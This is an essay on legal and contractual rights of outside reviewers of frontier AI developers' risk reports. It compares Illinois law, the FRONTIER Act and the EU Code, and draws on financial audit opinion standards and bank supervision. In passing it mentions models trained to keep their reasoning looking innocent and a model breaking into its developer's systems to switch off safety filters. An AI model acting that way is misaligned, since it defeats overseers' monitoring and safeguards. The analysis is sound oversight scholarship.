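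The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record dated September 9, lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent differing state rules. Illinois's law already lets developers comply by following a designated federal law instead, if that law requires equivalent audits.

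The EU's Code of Practice has applied since 2025 to the companies that signed it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act behind the Code is binding, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act.

### The terms compared

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess on an ongoing basis whether their precautions are good enough. The table uses the terms of the IVO assessment.

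| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (IVO assessment) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept a review | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Developers of such models with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| What the reviewer must get | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Timely access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment | "Appropriate" access to the model, information and time |
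| Who may redact | The developer | The developer, though officials can have a redaction reviewed | The developer, in its own published summary |
| What the public gets | A summary and the redacted report within 30 days | A summary and the redacted report within 30 days | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What follows a refusal | Possibly a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million a day and a court order | No penalty in the Code, but the Commission can demand the material itself |

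The wording on access matters most for embedded work. In Illinois, the auditor has a right to "materials", which clearly covers documents and logs but may not cover interviewing the engineer who ran a test. The federal bill lists staff and systems for both of its reviews, so it comes closer to the embedded evaluation that Amodei's second essay on pacing wants the law to require. Neither text gives reviewers the freedom to publish that he has also called for, because in both the developer redacts and publishes the report.

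Illinois officials don't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and if they ask for access, the developer may still make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. The law also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

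Under the federal bill, the IVO would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This would be an improvement because the developer could not soften the assessment before an official had read it. An official who thought a public redaction was too broad could ask the department to check it against the original within 30 days. The bill does not list the IVO among those who may request this check. METR has more power in this respect, because its contract with Anthropic lets it contest redactions publicly.

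Reviewers have more control over publication under the EU Code. A developer's report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must include or link to available reports by outside evaluators. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement. The developer usually drafts that agreement, so it could remove much of the evaluators' control.

The Code gives stronger protection to researchers who study a model after release. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access, and not to sue those who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Signatories may normally delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days. These commitments are a limited version of the safe harbour that outside researchers have been asking for.

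#### When an EU signatory can go without

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators before release if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt for biological weapons and still need an outside test for cyberattacks.

The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing review to the AI Office. This exception is sensible when qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also create the shortage by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

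### Following the plan, or having the right plan

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model on laboratory questions and to add filters if the score passes 60%. A compliance auditor checks that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and switched on the filters if required. If the questions measure textbook knowledge but novices mainly fail at practical work, the test is useless, yet the developer can still pass the audit.

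A compliance audit can still catch a lot. Anthropic's lapse with its biological weapons filters lasted eleven months, and an auditor comparing the company's promises with its logs might have found it sooner. But if auditors check only compliance, a developer does better by promising less. Illinois limits this somewhat by requiring every framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and handles risks from internal use. The federal bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

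The Illinois audit may also reach a little further than the law firms' summaries suggest. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the audit duty, and that section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a developer had called a risk low on plainly inadequate evidence could therefore report a violation. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which would usually cover an honest mistake in a threat model. Another clause, on equivalent federal laws, refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which supports the broader reading. No court has ruled on this, and a cautious auditor could check only procedures.

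The IVO assessment covers the soundness of the threat models. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a co-sponsor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". To judge that, it would have to ask whether the developer had understood how the harm might happen. The assessment also covers AI models that only the company's staff use.

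The bill's definition of "acceptable" makes the job harder. The anticipated benefits of a model must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, with benefits worth B and possible catastrophes that have probabilities pᵢ and losses Lᵢ, the test is

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could then pass despite a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Many people would find that far too permissive. The reviewer would also need to estimate the model's economic value, which METR and SecureBio have no special ability to do, and a generous estimate could let a model pass despite a large risk. A missing pathway would be as serious as a wrong probability, since it leaves a term out of the sum.

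SB 813 would also have covered the quality of a developer's precautions, but only for developers that asked for certification. RAISE requires no outside check of either compliance or soundness. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators test the model, while the developer sends its risk scenarios (the Code's name for threat models) and its justification to the AI Office. So in Europe, the right to review the whole argument belongs to a regulator. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is probably the surest way for an outside reviewer to get legal backing there.

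### A refused request for transcripts

A reviewer is examining the claim that a model gives novices little help with a biological weapon. She asks for 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the developer's laboratory test. The developer offers a table of scores instead and explains that the transcripts contain trade secrets and hazardous details.

#### Under Illinois law, from 2028

The auditor has to show that she reasonably needs the transcripts to judge compliance. If the developer promises in its framework that testers will try hard to draw out the model's full ability, she has a good argument, because the scores don't show how hard they tried. If the developer promises only to run the test and compare the score with a threshold, it can argue that the scores are enough. A vague framework therefore limits both what the auditor checks and what she can see.

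If the reviewer needs the transcripts, the developer can't refuse access just because they are secret. It can require her to read them on its premises, forbid copying and notes, and bind her to confidentiality. If it still refuses, it has broken one of the section's requirements, and she should describe that in her report as a material deviation. The developer must then publish the report within 30 days, though it may try to redact part of her explanation.

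The reviewer can't sue the developer. Only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, and the law's list of punishable violations doesn't mention refusing access. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the transcripts was not an audit "as required". Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law also expressly bars private lawsuits. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the developer would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a published refusal.

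Under the federal bill, an IVO could refer the refusal to the US attorney general, who could seek a court order and up to $1 million for every day the refusal continued. Even if nobody sued, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Illinois law requires the auditor to describe her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, but doesn't expressly require her to list what she asked for and didn't get.

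#### Under the EU Code

The evaluator can argue that "appropriate" information includes the transcripts. But Charnock and colleagues would put full transcripts of internal tests in their most demanding access level, so a developer offering less could plausibly claim to follow current best practice. The evaluator could run her own tests and keep the transcripts, but they wouldn't show how well the developer ran its test.

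The AI Office is in a better position because developers must give it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if it asks. Five samples are enough to show what the test looked like, but they give little information about how often something happened. Even if all five are clean, the true rate of bad transcripts could plausibly be as high as 45%, so the Office would need to ask for the larger sample.

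If the developer refuses the Commission's formal request for information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million. But the transcripts would go to the Commission, so the evaluator might never see them, and the public would learn about them only if the Commission chose to act publicly.

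#### Under a voluntary contract

A reviewer's access depends on the wording of the agreement and on how much the developer wants the review. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, so OpenAI could refuse to share the transcripts without breaching it. Apollo could then tell readers about the gap and narrow its conclusion, or it could withdraw and leave readers with no review.

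Voluntary review can still be quick. The Hugging Face investigators had nearly complete transcripts in less than three weeks, and an attorney general's lawsuit would hardly have been faster. Contracts work well when a developer has something to gain from openness, as OpenAI did after a very public failure. Reviewers most need a legal right when the developer has no such incentive.

No law required OpenAI to invite the outside reviewers. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger California's duty to report incidents, which mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. Illinois defines incidents about as narrowly. The federal bill would count any loss of control over a model as a critical incident. The Commerce Department could then order an extra assessment, which the developer could not decline.

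### Capture, scarcity and secrecy

Illinois's law partly answers the common objection that mandatory audits make auditors too friendly with the industry. It forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two run a joint business group. It also lets the developer choose its auditor again each year, so the auditor still has an incentive to please an important client.

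Licensing under the federal bill, by contrast, would give IVOs a reason to be strict. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the risk of losing a licence would also give IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which would bury the important ones. And because catastrophes are rare, a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years. It would also have little to fear from victims, because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct.

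Competent reviewers are scarce, and the texts mostly respond by allowing time or lowering the demand. Illinois gives the market until 2028 to supply auditors, and a firm can qualify with experience of hiring or contracting safety specialists. Under the federal bill, the IVO duty would begin for all covered companies a year after the first licensed organisation had room for even one client, and IVOs could subcontract specialist work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier federal draft that applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill's threshold is higher, so IVOs would have fewer companies to assess. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

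More auditors won't help much if they don't know what a good audit is. Illinois tells them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these offer little guidance on how to judge a threat model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards predate the most capable general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones. Early auditors will have to invent many of their methods, and two competent firms could reach different conclusions about the same company.

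Of developers' concerns, the texts address the loss of secrets most fully. Both American texts let reviewers see secret material but require them to accept security rules and redactions. These rules could be too strict. A ban on copying is reasonable for a 50-page report on a filter, but for a collection as large as the Hugging Face transcripts, it could rule out the AI-assisted searches that reviewers depend on, unless the developer supplied the search tools. The federal bill requires an IVO's restrictions to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, while the Illinois text has no such limit.

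Illinois forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law doesn't list the outside auditor among those recipients. An engineer who thinks the transcripts contradict the developer's table of scores would therefore be safer telling the attorney general than telling the auditor.

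## Financial audit: rights of access and qualified opinions

An engineer who is asked about her company's figures by a British financial auditor must answer, and lying is a crime. Financial auditors read contracts, bank records and board papers that the public never sees, then publish a short opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Reviewers of AI risk reports also try to draw a public conclusion from private evidence, but they have far weaker legal rights and no standard wording to tell readers that something is missing.

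### Books, explanations and lies

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* gives a British company's auditor access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers (the papers supporting each entry). The auditor can also demand whatever explanations "he thinks necessary" from officers, employees, anyone who holds the company's records, and its British subsidiaries. Former employees must also answer questions about the time they worked there. People may withhold legally privileged information, but the section makes no exception for trade secrets.

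Under section 499, the auditor decides which explanations are necessary, and the company can't draw up a list of approved interviewees. If the section covered AI reviews, Apollo could question any OpenAI employee and ask the three dismissed safety researchers about their time there. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer will be able to argue that an AI auditor doesn't reasonably need a set of transcripts.

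Under section 501 of the Act, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor a materially misleading answer risks up to two years in prison. Delaying or failing to answer is a minor offence, unless the person couldn't reasonably have supplied the information. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction.

An attestation made under such a law would be more reliable than the ones METR receives, because a manager who signed a checklist without caring whether it was true could go to prison, and so would have a good reason to check it first. An honest mistake, as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure in 2025 appears to have been, would not be an offence.

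The threat is weaker in practice than it sounds. Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016) describes a case against the camera maker Olympus, which had hidden losses for 13 years. Britain's Serious Fraud Office couldn't extradite the directors from Japan, so it prosecuted Olympus and its British subsidiary Gyrus over documents given to Gyrus's auditor. The courts held that the offence covers the people listed in section 499, such as officers and employees, but not the company under audit. The prosecutors dropped the case in November 2015.

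*Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, says that successful prosecutions for misleading auditors are almost unknown, while American regulators do win such cases. The article also criticises a rule that stops prosecutors from using what people tell an auditor as evidence against them for other crimes. That criticism seems too harsh, because prosecutors can still charge someone with misleading the auditor, and without the rule the law would force employees to incriminate themselves. An AI law that made engineers answer reviewers' questions would probably need the same protection.

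According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), auditors must report if they could not get all the information they needed. Section 507, which Better Regulation reproduces, makes it a crime for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly leave out that statement. A client therefore can't use a nondisclosure agreement to hide a gap in the evidence. An AI reviewer can usually disclose such a gap only if the contract allows it.

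### Pressure and departures

In the United States, section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7242*) forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, can enforce the section in civil cases. FindLaw's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* reports that the SEC added its detailed rules to an existing ban on falsifying company records. The SEC's examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel an audit because the auditor objects to the company's accounting.

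A similar rule would stop an AI developer from threatening to drop a reviewer over a harsh report. It would not remove the worry that influenced the drafting of the Hugging Face report, because the investigators didn't need a threat from OpenAI to think about whether they would be invited back.

Rules on auditors' departures deal better with this quieter pressure, because they make it harder to replace a critic without explanation. *Statement by auditor on ceasing to hold office* (2006), a part of the British Act, requires the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to write down the reasons for leaving, whatever they are. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or to go to court. The court can block circulation if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter". The auditor also sends a copy to the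 audit authority and, unless the court intervenes, to the public register of companies. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement in some routine cases.

American listed companies must announce an auditor's departure on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days (Securities Lawyer 101). According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2023), the required disclosures include whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, any qualified or adverse opinion in the past two years, and any disagreement serious enough that the auditor would have reported it if the company hadn't resolved it. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and should disclose if the auditor declines to write one (SEC guidance, 2008).

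Developers and reviewers could put the same duty into their contracts. If Anthropic stopped working with METR, both would have to publish their reasons within a fixed time, and readers could compare them. The statements might be bland. ICAEW's *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* urges auditors to improve theirs, which suggests that many of those are bland too. But the public would learn from even a bland statement that the reviewer was no longer working with the developer.

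### Four possible opinions

Auditors call an error material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If they find no material error and have enough evidence, they give a clean opinion. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the board that writes the international standards, sets out what happens otherwise:

| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
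|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them as a whole, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns something readers need in order to understand them.

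A scope limitation occurs when an auditor cannot obtain necessary evidence, even by another route. A fire may have destroyed the records, or the auditor may have started work too late to watch the staff count the stock. If managers caused the problem by restricting the audit, the auditor first asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion when the possible effect on the financial statements is confined. If the effect could be pervasive, the auditor resigns if possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The managers' refusal may also make the auditor more suspicious of fraud.

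AI reviewers have no agreed sequence like this, apart from resignation. The grid is well settled. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, revised its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) in May and left the grid unchanged.

The American standard, *AS 3105* (2017), comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It has the same types of opinion as the international standard. But if the client's own restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, even where the international standard might allow a qualified one.

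The American rule looks better suited to AI developers, because they control nearly all the evidence. A developer that could still get a qualified opinion after withholding its worst results would have a reason to withhold them. It might fairly object that some of its material, unlike most financial records, is hazardous. But the reviewer would lack the evidence even if the refusal were justified, and the developer could usually avoid this by letting her read the material on its premises.

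Under the PCAOB's wording rule, an auditor's exception has to concern what might be wrong with the accounts, so the auditor can't write "except for the limitation on our work". AI reviewers should follow the same rule and write "the model may be considerably more capable than reported" instead of "we did not see the transcripts", which describes only the reviewer's difficulties.

### Two opinions on a risk report

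Suppose a risk report covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage by the model, and concludes that all three risks are low. The developer gives the reviewer everything she needs on cyberattacks and sabotage. On biology it provides only a table of scores, and she has no way to test the model herself. She could write:

> **Qualified opinion.** Except for the possible effects of the matter below, the evidence supports the report's conclusions. The developer withheld the transcripts of its biology tests, so we could not establish whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. The model may give novices substantially more help than the report states.

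In another case, the developer provides only scores for all three threat models and won't let her speak to staff. Every conclusion now depends on tests whose quality she can't judge:

> **Disclaimer of opinion.** The developer withheld the evidence needed to assess its tests on all three threat models. We therefore express no opinion on the report's conclusions.

Without a form like the qualified opinion, a reviewer might publish ten pages of careful observations that a hurried reader, or the developer's press office, would take for approval.

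The amount of missing evidence doesn't by itself determine which opinion is right. The IAASB's model reports include a disclaimer of opinion where evidence is missing for a single item, and one missing fact could have pervasive effects in a risk report too. If a developer refused to disclose whether it had trained a model to keep its reasoning looking innocent, the reviewer could hardly rely on any test or monitor that depends on reading that reasoning.

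A qualified opinion can also be too generous if the report makes a claim about total risk. When the probabilities of separate catastrophes are small, the total is at most their sum:

R ≤ r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

Suppose the reviewer confirms that cyberattacks and sabotage each carry a risk of at most 0.1% but can't rule out a 2% risk from biology. The total could then be as high as 2.2%, nearly all of it from the part she couldn't check. She should disclaim an opinion on the total, though she could still usefully tell readers what she found about cyberattacks.

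Both auditing standards forbid auditors from approving individual items in a set of accounts while disclaiming an opinion on the whole, because the approvals could overshadow the disclaimer. Reviewers of threat models have a better case for doing this. An error in a company's inventory figure changes its profit and its tax, but a sound finding about a model's hacking ability usually remains sound even if nobody knows how good the model is at biology. There are exceptions, such as a model that could break into its developer's systems and might then switch off the biology filters. Similarly, the IAASB lets auditors disclaim an opinion in very rare cases because several uncertainties could interact, even when there is enough evidence on each.

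METR's May 2026 review doesn't fit the grid, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. A financial auditor who found good evidence elsewhere could give a clean opinion, since readers mainly want to know whether the figures are right. In a risk report the reasoning matters too, because the developer will probably use it again for the next model. A reviewer should therefore give separate opinions on the conclusion and the argument for it.

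### What would replace accounting standards

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules about what the company must count and how. AI reviewers have no such rules, and at present each developer mostly writes its own safety framework. A usable set of rules would have to specify which threat models a report must cover, what counts as a serious attempt to draw out a model's abilities, and when a developer may rely on results from an earlier model.

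Reviewers would also need a test of materiality. The simplest would treat an error as material if correcting it could change a decision, such as whether to release the model. If a developer estimates the probability of catastrophe at r and accepts anything up to T, the decision changes once the true risk exceeds the estimate by a factor of more than

T / r.

If a developer's limit is 0.1% and its estimate is 0.01%, the true risk could be ten times the estimate before the decision changed. If the estimate is 0.08%, a true risk just over 25% above it would change the decision. So a developer whose estimate is close to its own limit needs much better evidence than one whose estimate is far below it.

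Few risk reports give probabilities, and words such as "very low" don't allow this calculation. METR's grades for its objections are a practical start, but the definitions are METR's own, and another reviewer could grade the same flaw differently.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

The most detailed plan for AI audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI published with dozens of co-authors in January 2026. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could gain work from the plan. Private auditors with deep access to nonpublic information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including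 models that only its staff use.

The plan's main device is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much certainty an audit can provide:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
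| AAL-2 | See more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would work well alongside the opinion grid, because the opinion gives the auditor's conclusion and the level shows how much checking supports it. A clean opinion at AAL-1 could still depend on attestations like those OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5. METR's embedded work at Anthropic appears to go beyond AAL-1, but whether it reaches AAL-2 depends on how much six people have time to verify. The risk is that a company will advertise a clean audit and mention the level only in a footnote. This is less of a problem for investors, because auditors of listed companies all aim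 for the same "reasonable assurance".

Brundage and his co-authors also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would study slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, carry out extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. That would prevent a developer from using an old review to vouch for a new model. The developer would also have to tell the auditor promptly when something changed.

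The plan calls for a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to keep auditors honest. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The plan would use insurers and government purchasing rules to encourage audits, so it does not depend entirely on a new law.

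### Enron and Wirecard

Financial audit is a mixed precedent for these arrangements. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which hid debts in outside partnerships and collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose contents list includes limits on auditors' other services, rotation of the partners in charge, and audit committees (govinfo, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2002).

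The reforms left the client paying the auditor, as some AI developers pay their reviewers. They also created a dedicated regulator, the PCAOB, but even a dedicated regulator can miss a bad firm for years. In 2024 the SEC shut down the auditor BF Borgers over failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

A right to evidence only helps if auditors use it, as the case of the German payments company Wirecard shows. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years, reportedly without getting direct confirmation of large balances from a bank in Singapore. EY had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. A reviewer of an AI threat model makes the same mistake if they can search every log but rely on the developer's summary.

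The AI reviewer also has fewer outsiders to ask than a financial auditor does. A bank can independently confirm a company's balance to the auditor, but usually nobody outside an AI developer knows how it trained a model. A cloud company could perhaps confirm how much computing power the developer used.

These scandals don't prove that audits are useless, since audits may have deterred frauds that nobody can count. Investors eventually discovered the missing money at both companies, and regulators could then work out what the auditors had done wrong. If an AI reviewer wrongly accepts a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, the mistake may not show for years. Reviewers will therefore learn much more slowly than auditors which of their methods work.

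### Auditing a forecast

A threat model concerns harm that hasn't happened. Company accounts mostly describe the past year, but they also contain forecasts. A manufacturer must estimate how many products it will repair under warranty, and a bank must estimate how many borrowers won't repay.

Under AS 3105, an auditor doesn't need proof of how future events will turn out, because none exists yet. If the evidence available now supports the managers' estimate, a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate. If the managers withhold relevant evidence, that is a scope limitation. By the same rule, a reviewer of an AI threat model could accept that nobody knows whether terrorists will try to use the AI, and still refuse a clean opinion because the developer withheld its test transcripts.

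The rule works well for warranties because the auditor can compare earlier estimates with the repairs that followed. No developer has a record of past catastrophes to check its estimates against. A clean opinion on a threat model could therefore mean only that the developer used the available evidence properly, but many readers would take it to mean that the AI model is safe.

### Bank examiners

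Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners at large banks rather than to financial auditors. Examiners are government supervisors, and those assigned to the largest American banks may work there all year. They can see loan files, internal models and board papers, and question staff about problems long before the annual accounts appear. Their access clearly resembles METR's, but the other terms of the two groups' work are very different.

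| | Financial auditor | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law and contract | Law | Contract |
| What the public gets | An opinion every year | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or most findings | METR's findings, with some redactions |
| Power over the company | Can withhold a clean opinion | The agency can order changes | Can publish criticism |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the banks, through fees to the agency | METR's donors |

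American law treats most of what bank examiners find as confidential, and a bank can't publish the rating they give it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors learned this only when the Federal Reserve published a review after the collapse. The bank's auditor, KPMG, had given it a clean opinion 14 days before it failed. KPMG may well have been right about the accounts, but the supervisors, who knew most about the bank's weaknesses, were not allowed to tell the public.

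Bank examiners can accept having to keep their findings confidential because their agency can order a bank to raise more capital or stop a risky practice. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. If its findings were equally confidential, it could only advise the company, even with a supervisor's level of access. The right to publish therefore matters far more for METR than it would for an examiner.

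The main argument for keeping bank examiners' findings secret is also weaker for AI. If examiners announced that a bank was in trouble, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. Announcing that a developer's threat model is badly argued may hurt its share price or sales, but doesn't make the AI model more dangerous. The closest parallel is an unrepaired security flaw, which justifies only a short delay in publication.
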